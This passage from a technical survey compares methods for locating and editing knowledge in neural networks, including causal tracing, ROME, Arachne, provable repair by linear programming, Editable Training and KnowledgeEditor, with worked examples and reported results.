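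To test the role of the MLP layers, Meng and colleagues restored a hidden state as before but froze the later MLP contributions at that token in their corrupted form. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. Freezing attention instead of the MLP contributions produced no similar pattern. They inferred that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject when they process the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

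Causal tracing locates hidden states, not weights, so Meng and colleagues also had to hypothesize that the weights of these MLP layers store the fact. They tested this hypothesis with ROME, which rewrites the second weight matrix of one such layer.

CARE and causal tracing both intervene on a network's internal values and measure the effect on its output. CARE sets a neuron to one value across many inputs to find the source of a defect, whereas causal tracing restores an internal state while the network processes a damaged input, to find the source of a correct answer. The two papers appeared two months apart and both rely on Judea Pearl's theory of causality, but the two groups probably developed their methods independently because they drew on different earlier work. Sun and colleagues based CARE on work on explaining the predictions of neural networks, and Meng and colleagues based causal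 tracing on studies of gender bias in language models.

The knowledge neurons method of Dai and colleagues (2022) is closer to Arachne. As Meng and colleagues describe it, the method uses gradients to find the neurons that matter for a fact, then changes the corresponding rows of an MLP weight matrix. In their test on CounterFact, it raised the share of cases in which the requested answer was more likely than the original only from 22.2% to 28.7%, and the neighbourhood score fell from 78.1 to 72.9. The poor result could come from the choice of neurons or from the crude way of changing them, so it is weak evidence against localising by gradient. Meng and colleagues also report that causal tracing gave more informative maps than a gradient-based method.

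### What the choice of layer does

An alternative to localising a fault is to edit each layer in turn and compare the results. Sinitsin and colleagues did this with ResNet-18, the image classifier in their CIFAR-10 experiments. They separately edited the four groups of layers, called chains, that form its main part. The table shows the drawdown in percentage points.

| Part edited | With gradient descent | With RMSProp |
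|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 3.8 | 2.29 |
| First chain | 18.3 | 22.8 |
| Second chain | 7.7 | 1.85 |
| Third chain | 5.3 | 1.77 |
| Fourth chain | 4.76 | 1.99 |

Editing the first chain did by far the most damage with both gradient descent and RMSProp. Gradient descent did the least damage when it could change the whole network, while RMSProp did the least when it changed only the third chain.

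Results from provable repair are similar. The method computes the smallest change to a chosen layer that meets the specification, which allows a fair comparison between layers. Repairing SqueezeNet on 400 of the difficult photographs caused a drawdown of 5.1 points with the best layer and 51.4 with the worst, and early layers tended to be worst. With all 752 photographs, two of the ten layers had no solution, and the computation ran out of time on another. In the aircraft network, only the last layer had a solution. But the last layer is not always the best choice. In the network for handwritten digits, repairing the second of three layers instead of the last more than halved the drawdown, to 2.4 points, and still gained 42.9 points in fog, only slightly less than repairing the last layer.

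Early layers of an image classifier are probably harder to edit because all later layers depend on the features they compute. This supports restricting Arachne to the last layer as a precaution, but it does not show that the last layer causes the error. Sun and colleagues call the same restriction in another repair method unjustified.

Usman and colleagues compared repairing an inner layer with repairing the output layer and found that neither was consistently better. On a digit classifier with a backdoor, repairing the output layer raised accuracy on poisoned images by 45.56 points, while repairing the layer before it raised accuracy by only 1.81. On an ordinary digit classifier of lower quality, repairing the inner layer raised accuracy by 0.20 points, and repairing the output layer did not improve it. They concluded that different models and failures may need repairs in different layers.

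Meng and colleagues applied ROME at different layers and tokens in GPT-2 XL. Generality and locality were both best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Generality peaked at layer 18, close to where causal tracing found the strongest effect. The researchers took this agreement as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts. But both results are averages over many facts, so they don't show whether tracing a particular fact helps to edit that fact.

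### The test by Hase and colleagues

If causal tracing shows where to edit, edits should work better at layers where tracing finds more of the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the MLP layers and applied ROME separately at nine of the model's 28 layers, including layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J.

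They measured the success of an edit with a rewrite score, the share of the possible increase in the requested answer's probability that the edit achieved:

(p′ − p) / (1 − p),

where p and p′ are the probabilities before and after the edit. An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. They expressed the tracing effect in a similar way, as the share of the lost probability that restoring the states around a layer recovered.

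Hase and colleagues found that the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. In their regressions, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%. Tracing a fact therefore adds almost nothing to a prediction of ROME's success once the edited layer is known. Many facts also had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 16 to 20, but ROME and its successor MEMIT edited them successfully in early layers.

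One weakness of this first result is that ROME almost always succeeds. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. That leaves little variation for tracing to explain, and the choice of layer probably explains so much of it mostly because of failures in the last layer. Hase and colleagues' further experiments mostly address this weakness. The result held for generality and locality, for GPT-2 XL, for the zsRE questions, for another way of localising facts, and for fine-tuning limited to one or five layers. Across all combinations of task and method, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more variation for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 points.

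They also considered whether knowing where a fact is stored might be more useful for erasing it, or making the model more confident of it, than for inserting a new one. They tried both tasks, and also trained the model to give the answer it had produced for the noisy prompt, but tracing still hardly helped. The relation was clearest when they trained the model to give the correct answer despite noise in the subject's name, a task that closely imitates causal tracing and has little practical use. Even then, the tracing effect explained only about 3% more of the variation.

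### Replies and later evidence

Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well, because the layers all add to the same running sum. If so, part of the criticism is weaker, because causal tracing would only need to identify the right range of layers, not the exact layer where a particular fact has its strongest effect. But the rewrite score was also high at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J, well outside the middle.

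Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that information accumulates from layer to layer, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They also find this puzzling, because later layers need suitable input from earlier ones and arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers makes it work badly. Meng and colleagues cite a study that found the opposite about swapping layers.

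Causal tracing may still be useful for choosing the token. ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject than at other tokens, as tracing suggested. Hase and colleagues accept this but note that nobody had tested it fact by fact. In their view, tracing shows where a model carries information during a computation, which is a different question from where changing its weights works best.

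The reverse inference has problems too. Researchers often treat a successful edit to a component as proof that they have located a behaviour there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) gives a counterexample involving truthfulness. The best possible edit to a few attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, made a model about as truthful as fine-tuning all its weights did, and editing even a single head could achieve this. The paper nevertheless concludes that the behaviour was not localised in the edited heads. By the same reasoning, ROME's success in editing the middle layers doesn't prove that facts are stored there.

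Two papers from 2026 also question how precisely tracing can locate a fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) used different prompts to trace the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The strongest layer was 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and 20 for a third wording. These layers are in roughly the same region, so tracing may identify a range of layers even if it cannot identify a single one, though this example covers only one fact.

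*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. Causal tracing, a gradient-based method and switching off MLP layers all identified the same region, so the choice of localisation method made little difference. In LLaDA, the layers with strong tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing still worked in later layers where the tracing effect had declined. These correlations compare layers, not individual facts, so they do not contradict Hase and colleagues, but they show that the agreement Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL does not extend to every model. The researchers therefore chose where to edit by measuring the results of edits directly.

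Practice has only partly changed. *Moir* (2026) still traces facts in each of six models and edits the consecutive layers with the largest summed indirect effect. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses tracing to select layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, but also compares eight ranges of layers by making the same 1,000 edits in each. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) considers the compute-intensive tracing step hard to justify after Hase and colleagues' result. Testing edits in a few ranges of layers is safer because it directly measures how well they work there.

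### The same doubt in classifier repair

Researchers repairing classifiers had already encountered part of this doubt. In 2020, Sinitsin and colleagues chose layers by measuring drawdown, and the provable-repair experiments used the same method a year later. Usman and colleagues found that the better layer changed with the model and the failure, but still hoped localisation might help to choose it. The comparisons of Arachne and CARE with random selection tested whether localisation improved the repair at all. None of these papers applied Hase and colleagues' more specific test by checking whether the errors with the clearest localisation were also the easiest to repair at that location.

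The positive results for CARE and the negative ones for causal tracing are compatible because the two methods select different things. CARE selects a tenth of the neurons for a search with a limited number of attempts. Causal tracing selects among a few dozen layers, and ROME can write a fact into almost any of them. CARE helps partly by making the search smaller, since a search over every weight did not converge in the available time. But random selections of the same size removed hardly any of the backdoors, so for those networks the causal scores also helped find neurons where a repair would work.

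## Computing a repair for a classifier by search or linear programming

Once researchers have chosen which weights to change, they need to find new values. Arachne searches by trying many combinations of values on real images. Provable repair instead expresses the desired outputs as linear inequalities and either solves them exactly or shows that no solution exists.

### Candidate weights as particles

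The two versions of the Arachne paper use different search algorithms and different classifiers, so their results are not directly comparable. In the first version, from December 2019, Sohn and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation. A particle is a list of candidate values, one for each selected weight. Arachne creates 100 particles and draws their values from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the weights of the last layer. To score a particle, Arachne puts its values into the classifier and runs the classifier on the misclassified images and on 200 images that the classifier originally got right.

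After each round of scoring, every particle moves:

v′ = χ [v + r₁(p − x) + r₂(g − x)]

x′ = x + v′

Here x is the particle's position and v its velocity, p is the best position this particle has visited, and g is the best position any particle has visited. The numbers r₁ and r₂ are random, between 0 and 4.1, and χ is a constant of about 0.73 that keeps the particles from diverging. Suppose a particle has the value 0.5 for some weight and a velocity of 0.1, its best value so far is 0.6, and the best in the swarm is 0.9. If both random numbers are 1, the new velocity is 0.73 × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4) ≈ 0.44, and the value moves to 0.94. The search stops after 100 rounds, or earlier if ten rounds in a row bring no improvement.

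The score, or fitness, has one term for the misclassified images and one for the images that should stay correct:

fitness = (N_patched + 1) / (L_neg + 1) + (N_intact + 1) / (L_pos + 1)

N_patched is the number of misclassified images that the candidate weights correct, and N_intact is the number of correctly classified images that stay correct. L_neg and L_pos are the losses on the originally misclassified and originally correct images, respectively. The losses can show progress before any predicted label changes. Gradient descent could not use the two counts because they change in jumps, but a particle swarm uses only the score, not its gradient.

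With one misclassified image and 200 correct ones, the second term dominates. Suppose all 200 images stay correct with an average loss of 0.10, which makes the second term 201 / 1.10 ≈ 182.7. A candidate that corrects the misclassified image and lowers its loss from 2 to 0.5 raises the first term from 0.33 to 1.33. But if it also raises the average loss on the 200 images to 0.11, the second term falls by about 1.6, and the candidate scores worse than the original weights even though it classifies every image correctly. This imbalance may help explain why Arachne almost never caused any of the 200 images to be misclassified but often failed to correct the one it was meant to repair.

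### What Arachne corrected and what it broke

In the single-image experiment, the repairs hardly affected overall accuracy. Average test accuracy went from 69.99% to 70.03% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.91% to 83.79% on clothing images. Sohn and colleagues attribute the small gains to the classifiers' incomplete training, which left room for easy improvements.

The best-known result of the first version is a 27.5% reduction in the most frequent CIFAR-10 confusion, cats classified as dogs. The abstract describes the classifier as pre-trained, but Sohn and colleagues had deliberately stopped its training early. The 27.5% reduction was on training images, and on test images it was 21.3%. Still, each repair used only five misclassified cat images, so the correction extended to other images.

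It did so mainly by making the classifier more likely to answer "cat". On the 10,000 test images, the average repair corrected 90 images of cats and caused errors on 51 images of dogs. Sohn and colleagues accept that Arachne shifts priorities within the network and does not teach it anything new. They compared Arachne with fine-tuning on the same few images. The table shows the average number of test images affected by repairs of the most frequent confusion.

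| Classifier | Method | Corrected | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Arachne | 106.2 | 97.8 | +8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | 549.0 | 452.0 | +97.0 |
| Clothing | Arachne | 67.0 | 88.8 | −21.8 |
| Clothing | Fine-tuning | 140.8 | 122.1 | +18.7 |

Fine-tuning left both classifiers more accurate than Arachne did, but on CIFAR-10 it changed about five times as many predictions, many of them for classes unrelated to cats or dogs. Which method has better locality therefore depends on whether locality is measured by lost accuracy or by changed predictions.

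### The later version of Arachne

For the later version, Sohn and colleagues trained the classifiers fully and replaced the particle swarm with differential evolution. This algorithm makes a new candidate from three existing ones, a, b and c:

v = a + F(b − c),

where F is a random number between 0.5 and 1. It mixes some of these values into a fourth candidate and keeps the result if it scores at least as well as that candidate did. The fitness function is new too. An image counts 1 if the classifier gets it right and 1 / (loss + 1) if not, and the misclassified images count α times as much as the others, with α normally set to 10. Because a correct image always counts 1, small changes in its loss can no longer outweigh a repair.

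The new version corrected 83% of the cats classified as dogs that it used for the repair, and 71% of those it had not used. However, lower accuracy on dogs offset most of the gain. With α at 10, accuracy on cats rose by 40 percentage points and accuracy on dogs fell by 37. With α at 1, the gain was 5.7 points and the loss 3.8. Such a trade achieves little if the two classes matter equally, but it makes more sense if one mistake is much more dangerous than the reverse, as with the misread stop sign.

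Arachne did much worse on errors of mixed types, because a shift from one class towards another cannot correct errors between many different pairs of classes. Given a random tenth of all the CIFAR-10 classifier's mistakes, it corrected 10.8% of them. The paper's text gives 0.31% as the share of correctly classified images that became misclassified after the repair, but the results table gives 3.1%, and the reported change in accuracy fits the higher figure.

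Sohn and colleagues also compared Arachne with Apricot, an earlier repair method that alternates between adjusting weights and further training. Across five classifiers, with three types of error for each, Arachne corrected 61.3% of unseen errors of the targeted type and Apricot corrected 10.2%. The comparison favours Arachne somewhat, because Apricot aims to improve overall accuracy and because Sohn and colleagues cut its additional training from 20 passes over the data to five to save time. They also ran Apricot only once per error type, but ran Arachne 30 times.

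When a search of this kind fails, it is unclear whether no values of the selected weights would correct the error or the search missed values that would.

### Repair as a verification problem

A neural-network verifier takes a fixed network and either finds an input on which it violates a given property or proves that none exists. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) instead fix an input the network gets wrong and treat the changes to one layer's weights as the unknowns. The verifier then determines whether any changes no larger than some limit δ produce the desired output. Repeating this with larger and smaller limits narrows down the smallest possible repair.

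The output layer is the easy case. In the paper's example, the last two hidden nodes return 0 and 2 for a certain input, and the network's two outputs are −2 and 2. The network therefore chooses class 2, and the repair should raise the score of class 1 to at least the same level. Only the node that returns 2 can make a difference. If w₃ and w₄ are the changes to its two outgoing weights, the outputs become

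2(−1 + w₃) and 2(1 + w₄).

The first is at least as large as the second if w₃ − w₄ ≥ 2. The solution with the smallest maximum change is w₃ = 1 and w₄ = −1. All these conditions are linear, so this is a linear program, which means minimising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves linear programs with many thousands of unknowns.

A change to an earlier layer passes through further ReLUs before it reaches the output, so the conditions are no longer linear. The general problem is NP-complete, and in practice solving time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Each additional faulty input increases the solving time further, because the verifier needs another copy of the network for it.

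Goldberger and colleagues tried the method on a small digit classifier with 100 watermarks, secret images that the owner has trained the network to label oddly so that it can be recognised later. They computed the smallest change to the output layer that would make the network forget a watermark. When they minimised the largest change to any weight, forgetting one watermark lowered accuracy on ordinary digits from 97% to 87% on average, and forgetting five lowered it to 59%. When they minimised the sum of all changes, accuracy after forgetting one watermark averaged 94% but fell to 56% in the worst case. Removing a watermark is an unusual edit, but the problem applies to minimal repair in general, because the proof concerns only the size of the change to the weights, and a small change can still alter many predictions.

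Goldberger and colleagues also tried to repair a collision-avoidance network for aircraft. They repaired the known violation, ran a verifier to find another, added it to the list and started again. Three repairs reduced the number of violations, but they then stopped because the verifier had been running for days without establishing whether any remained.

### The two effects of a ReLU weight

Sotoudeh and Thakur found a way to make the problem linear for any single layer. They start from the observation that a weight in a ReLU network affects the output in two ways. Their example has one input x and three hidden nodes. For x between 0 and 2, only the second and third nodes are ever on, and the output is

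y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

Below x = 1 the third node is off, so y = −x. Above x = 1 both nodes are on, so y = −x + x − 1 = −1. The network is therefore linear on each side of x = 1. Every ReLU network divides its inputs into linear regions in this way, though a large network has very many of them.

Now suppose that a repair doubles the third node's weight on x, so that the node computes ReLU(2x − 1). Where both nodes are on, the output changes from −1 to x − 1. But the third node now switches on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1, so the border moves too. The input x = 0.75 is now on the other side of the border, and its output rises from −0.75 to −0.25.

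For a general weight w, the output at x = 0.75 is −0.75 + ReLU(0.75w − 1). It stays at −0.75 until w reaches 4/3, then rises. A solver has to consider both cases for every node and every faulty input, so the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

The Decoupled DNN separates the two effects. It contains two copies of the network, the activation channel and the value channel, which receive the same input. The activation channel works like the original network and determines which nodes are on. The value channel computes the output, but each of its nodes is on exactly when the matching node in the activation channel is on, regardless of its own input sum. As long as both channels keep the original weights, the output is the same as the original network's.

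A repair changes only the value channel. Because the activation channel is unchanged, the borders between regions do not move, and each input turns on the same nodes as before. The output then depends linearly on the weights of any one layer of the value channel. Changing two layers at once would break this linearity, because the changes would multiply each other. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, the value channel uses the function's tangent at the point given by the activation channel.

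### The smallest repair as a linear program

In the example, the original network returns −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur want the repaired network N′ to satisfy

−1 ≤ N′(0.5) ≤ −0.8 and −0.2 ≤ N′(1.5) ≤ 0.

Let Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes to the weights from x to the three hidden nodes, and Δ₄ the change to the constant that the third node adds. At x = 0.5 only the second node is on, and at x = 1.5 the second and third are. The outputs are therefore

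N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄.

The requirement at x = 0.5 means Δ₂ must lie between 0.6 and 1. The smallest choice, 0.6, lowers the output at x = 1.5 to −1.9, so Δ₃ and Δ₄ together have to raise it by at least 1.7. A unit of Δ₃ raises it by 1.5 and a unit of Δ₄ by only 1, so the solution with the smallest total change is Δ₃ = 1.7 / 1.5 ≈ 1.13 and Δ₄ = 0. The complete repair is (0, 0.6, 1.13, 0), and the outputs become exactly −0.8 and −0.2.

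A linear-programming solver does the same for a layer with thousands of weights. It can minimise either the sum of the changes, as here, or the largest change. A classifier must score the correct class higher than each of the others, so with nine classes, each image contributes eight inequalities. If the solver finds no solution, this proves that no change to that layer of the value channel meets the requirements.

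The example also shows how little the guarantee covers. In the repaired network, y is −1.6x below the border and about 0.53x − 1 above it, so at x = 1 the output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47. The original network passed through −1 there without a jump, and an ordinary ReLU network cannot have one. The specification did not include x = 1, so the repair is correct and minimal, but it has changed the function considerably between the two specified points.

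### From single points to whole regions

A specification can also cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose the output should lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The border at x = 1 divides this interval into two pieces, and the repaired network's output is a straight line on each piece. A straight line stays within the limits if both its ends do, so the repair only needs to enforce the limits at four key points: 0.5, 1 as the end of the left piece, 1 as the start of the right piece, and 1.5.

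The requirement at x = 0.5 makes Δ₂ at least −0.2, and the one at the end of the left piece makes it at most −0.2. So Δ₂ is −0.2, and the other three changes can be zero. Changing this one weight repairs every point in the interval. The output now runs from −0.4 at x = 0.5 to −0.8 at the border, and back up to −0.7 at x = 1.5.

In more dimensions, the pieces are polygons or polytopes (their higher-dimensional equivalents), and the key points are their corners. The method depends on the fixed borders of the Decoupled DNN, since in an ordinary network the repair would move the corners. Unlike repair at single points, it also requires activation functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU.

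### Three experiments

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on SqueezeNet, a handwritten-digit classifier, and the aircraft network that Goldberger and colleagues had tried to repair. They compared it with fine-tuning, using two settings in the first two experiments. The SqueezeNet experiment had no generalization set.

| Task | Method | Generalization (points) | Drawdown (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
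| 752 photographs | Provable repair, best layer | – | 5.3 | 8 min |
| | Fine-tuning, setting 1 | – | 15.4 | 1 h 22 min |
| | Fine-tuning, setting 2 | – | 13.4 | 2 h 33 min |
| Digits in fog, 100 lines | Provable repair, second layer | 42.9 | 2.4 | 11 min |
| | Provable repair, last layer | 46.0 | 5.9 | 18 s |
| | Fine-tuning, setting 1 | 37.7 | 31.4 | 3 s |
| | Fine-tuning, setting 2 | 60.0 | 3.2 | 2 s |
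| Aircraft, 10 slices | Provable repair, last layer | 94.7 | 0 | 21 s |
| | Fine-tuning | 96.0 | 11.9 | stopped after 1 h 18 min |

On the photographs, provable repair and fine-tuning both corrected all 752 images, and provable repair caused much less drawdown. But its drawdown of 5.3 points is for the best layer, which Sotoudeh and Thakur found by repairing each layer in turn and measuring the drawdown. Repairing the worst layer caused a drawdown of 58.8 points. Someone who didn't know which layer to repair would have to try them all, which took four hours and ten minutes in sequence, or an hour and 26 minutes in parallel. Provable repair then loses most of its time advantage over fine-tuning but keeps its advantage in drawdown.

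The fog experiment is less favourable to provable repair than Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest. They write that fine-tuning sometimes generalized slightly better, but with higher drawdown. With 100 lines, however, the better fine-tuning setting gained 14 points more than the last-layer repair and had lower drawdown. Only the second-layer repair had even lower drawdown, and it gained 17 points less than that fine-tuning setting.

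Provable repair also needs no search for good settings. Fine-tuning does, because its other setting lost 31.4 points with 100 lines and left the network's accuracy close to chance with 50. Provable repair guarantees the right label for every degree of fog along all 100 lines, which came to 16,024 key points, whereas fine-tuning can be tested only on a sample of those images.

The safety property for the aircraft network allows either of two instructions, but a linear program cannot express this choice. At each key point, Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore required whichever of the two the original network had scored higher. They repaired the network on ten two-dimensional slices of the range of situations that the property covers. The repaired network was still right in all 5,466 situations in which the original had been right, and it corrected 5,176 of another 5,466 in which the original had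 been wrong. Fine-tuning corrected slightly more, 5,250, but made the network wrong in 650 of the situations it had previously gotten right. Fine-tuning also failed at the repair itself, increasing the number of sampled repair points at which the network was wrong from three to 181.

The 290 situations that provable repair left uncorrected lie outside the ten slices, so the repaired network satisfies the property at every point on the slices but still violates it elsewhere. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that Goldberger and colleagues repaired only three points in several days, while their own method handled more than 150,000 key points in under 30 seconds. Most of those days were spent verifying the property over its full five-dimensional range, which Sotoudeh and Thakur did not attempt. Their method is faster because it solves a linear program instead of an NP-complete problem, but the times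 are not directly comparable because the two methods were meant to prove different things.

### Where provable repair stops working

The number of dimensions is the main limit on repairing regions. For a region of n dimensions and a network with m nodes, the expected number of linear pieces grows roughly as mⁿ. With the available software, Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute the pieces along a line for a large network, or on a plane for a medium-sized one. An image of a foggy digit has 784 pixels, so a set of lines covers only a tiny fraction of the possible images. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (2023) introduced BIRDNN, which repairs whole regions of the aircraft networks with a weaker guarantee. Its repairs are "probably approximately correct", meaning they hold with high probability and up to a small error.

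The linear program also has no solution for some layers, as happened in both the aircraft network and SqueezeNet. Changing several layers together might work when changing any one of them does not, but a single linear program cannot express such a change. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest repairing different layers in turn. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, extended the verification approach to several layers with a tool called 3M-DNN.

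Another drawback is that the result is no longer an ordinary network. It has two sets of weights for the repaired layer and takes somewhat more computation to run. Sotoudeh and Thakur left converting it back into a standard network to future work, and Tao, Nawas and colleagues later developed a provable repair method that preserves the architecture.

Transformers remain difficult to repair because of their size. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that provable repair of transformers had been confined to the final classification layer, while methods for inner layers had worked only on small networks. A final layer with two classes has few weights to adjust, so it can satisfy only a limited number of inequalities. WARP therefore changes the much larger layer before it. It keeps the ordinary architecture and approximates the effect of a weight change as linear, which is accurate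 only for small changes. It solves for the smallest change that corrects the faulty inputs and preserves a chosen set of correct ones, then recomputes the approximation at the new weights and repeats. Finally, it checks whether the actual network meets the requirements.

In tests on two text classifiers, WARP corrected the label of every misclassified input and preserved the label of every correctly classified input chosen for protection. On unseen attacks of the same kind, it was up to 18.8 points more accurate than gradient-based methods. Hsu and colleagues first fine-tune the network briefly if the chosen layer has too little influence on the output, and they selected the test inputs only after this step, so their figures for preserved behaviour leave out any damage from the fine-tuning. They describe ROME and MEMIT as heuristics without formal guarantees, but their own guarantees cover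 classifiers that choose between a few labels, not models that generate text.

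## Learning to edit, from image classifiers to language models

Arachne and provable repair compute each correction separately, for a network that was not originally trained to make later changes easier. The alternative is to do extra computation in advance, so that a later correction takes only a few gradient steps and does little damage to the network's other predictions. Sinitsin et al. did this for image classifiers with Editable Training. De Cao et al. and Mitchell et al. then applied the idea to language models, and both discuss Editable Training as a predecessor whose drawbacks they wanted to avoid.

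### Rehearsing edits during training

Editable Training adds a practice edit to each step of ordinary training:

1. Take a training image and choose a label for it at random.
2. Starting from the current weights θ, run up to ten gradient steps until the network gives the image that label. The result is θ′.
3. Measure whether the edit succeeded and how much it changed the predictions for other images.
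4. Adjust θ, the weights before the edit, so that such edits work better in future.

The training objective combines three terms:

L_base(θ) + c_edit · max(0, l(θ′)) + c_loc · KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ′)

L_base is the ordinary loss. The function l is the log probability of the leading label minus that of the requested one. If the edited network gives the leading label a probability of 0.5 and the requested label 0.4, the penalty is log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.22. The last term is the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the edit, averaged over ordinary images. The constants c_edit and c_loc weight the two penalties.

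Step 4 requires backpropagation (working out gradients backwards through a computation with the chain rule) through the edit itself. After a single gradient step of size α, θ′ = θ − α∇l(θ), so the derivative of θ′ with respect to θ is

I − α∇²l(θ),

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²l contains the second derivatives of l. Because of this second term, training adjusts not only the network's predictions but also the direction in which a future edit will move the weights. The approach comes from meta-learning, which trains networks so that they can learn new tasks quickly. Sinitsin and colleagues also let training choose the step size α.

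### Results on images and translation

On CIFAR-10, Editable Training roughly halved the damage from an edit without making the unedited classifier noticeably worse. The table compares it with ordinary training on the same ResNet-18 architecture, across 1,000 independent edits with random labels.

| Training | Edit method and layers | Error rate before edits | Drawdown (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
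| Ordinary | Gradient descent, whole network | 6.3% | 3.8 |
| Editable, c_loc = 0.01 | Gradient descent, whole network | 6.34% | 1.42 |
| Ordinary | RMSProp, third chain | 6.3% | 1.77 |
| Editable, c_loc = 0.01 | RMSProp, third chain | 6.31% | 0.86 |
| Editable, c_loc = 0.1 | RMSProp, third chain | 7.19% | 0.65 |

A stronger penalty on changed predictions reduced drawdown further, but the classifier then made more errors before any edits. Training also took about 2.5 times as long as usual. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for existing predictions, achieved part of the gain with less computation. It reduced the drawdown of an ordinarily trained classifier from 1.77 to 1.24 points, though 1.9% of the edits then failed.

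For ImageNet, Sinitsin and colleagues fine-tuned already trained networks with the same two penalties, replacing the ordinary loss with one that kept the predictions close to the original network's. The fine-tuning hardly helped when they edited existing layers of ResNet-18, reducing drawdown only from 3.89 to 3.78 points. It helped much more when they added a new layer near the output and edited only that layer. Drawdown was then 0.57 points, compared with 2.80 for a network with the same extra layer but no practice edits. On DenseNet-169, a deeper network, the corresponding figures were 0.96 and 1.67.

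Drawdown also depended on the choice of practice edits. A network is more likely to mistake a bird for a plane than for a truck, so realistic corrections differ from random relabelling. When the network was edited to label each of 1,000 difficult photographs correctly, drawdown was 1.62 points without practice edits and 0.314 with random practice labels. It was 0.146 when the practice labels followed the ranks that correct answers typically have among a network's guesses. Practising on 6,500 other difficult photographs gave a drawdown of 0.167, which was no better.

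The same method worked on a small transformer that translates German into English. An edit had to make a chosen translation more probable than the most likely alternatives. Translation quality before any edit stayed the same, at about 34.8 on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations. The average loss from an edit fell from 0.76 to 0.35 BLEU points, and to 0.17 with smaller steps.

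### Why the method did not scale

Editable Training must change a model before anyone can edit it. The KL penalty discourages changed predictions but does not rule them out, so an owner who has already tested a language model would have to test it again. De Cao and colleagues also object that retraining a large pre-trained model is expensive and that the results depend on many settings, including the penalty weights and the choice of layers.

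The other obstacle is memory, because training has to store the intermediate results of the practice edit and compute second derivatives. It also has to adjust the whole model, even if later edits change only the last layers, and keep a separate copy of the original model for comparison. Mitchell and colleagues could not run their version of the method on models with 2.7 billion weights or more, although they had not used the available memory-saving techniques.

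On small models, however, Editable Training was as good as the methods that replaced it, and sometimes better. On distilGPT-2, which has 82 million weights, it reached an edit success of 0.93 and raised perplexity by 0.094, while MEND reached 0.86 and raised perplexity by 0.225. Language-model researchers moved away from Editable Training because of the computing resources it needed and the changes it made to the unedited model, rather than the quality of its edits.

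### KnowledgeEditor

De Cao and colleagues left the language model alone and trained a separate network to edit it. Their method, KnowledgeEditor, uses a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs weights, or changes to weights, for another network. It reads the question, the old answer and the requested one, and produces vectors that rescale the ordinary gradient. For a weight matrix W, the change is

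ΔW = s · (A ⊙ ∇L + B),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the requested answer, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that can leave the matrix almost unchanged. A and B are matrices with as many entries as W, but each is the product of two vectors, so the hypernetwork needs to produce only four vectors and one number. A version without the gradient learned far too slowly.

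During training, the hypernetwork minimises the loss on the requested answer while keeping the KL divergence on other inputs below a limit. Whenever more than 90% of edits succeed, the limit shrinks by a fifth, until it reaches a chosen minimum. In tests on BART, a small question-answering model, the edited model kept 98.7% of its original answers to other questions, compared with 67.6% after fine-tuning all layers. Edits succeeded in 94.7% of cases, compared with 100% for fine-tuning. Applying KnowledgeEditor's update repeatedly raised success to 99.2% and lowered the share of answers kept only slightly, to 97.8%.

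The same experiments tested whether small changes to the weights keep predictions stable. When De Cao and colleagues limited the size of the weight change instead of the KL divergence, the edited model repeated only 46.7% of its original answers. Mitchell and colleagues cite this finding as a caution about methods that look for the smallest change in weights, including provable repair. The finding does not refute provable repair, because that method solves for each change exactly and restricts it to one layer.

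KnowledgeEditor also learns which weights to change. Its largest changes to BART were not where the gradient was largest, and many were in the attention weights that determine which tokens the model draws on. De Cao and colleagues suggest that such patterns could show how a model stores facts, but as evidence of storage, a pattern of successful changes has the same weakness as ROME's success in the middle layers.

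### MEND and the rank-one gradient

MEND also trains separate networks, but they transform the gradient directly, which is difficult because the gradient is so large. A weight matrix in a large model has about 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, so its gradient has 100 million entries. Even a single linear layer that turned this gradient into two vectors of length 10,000 would need two trillion weights.

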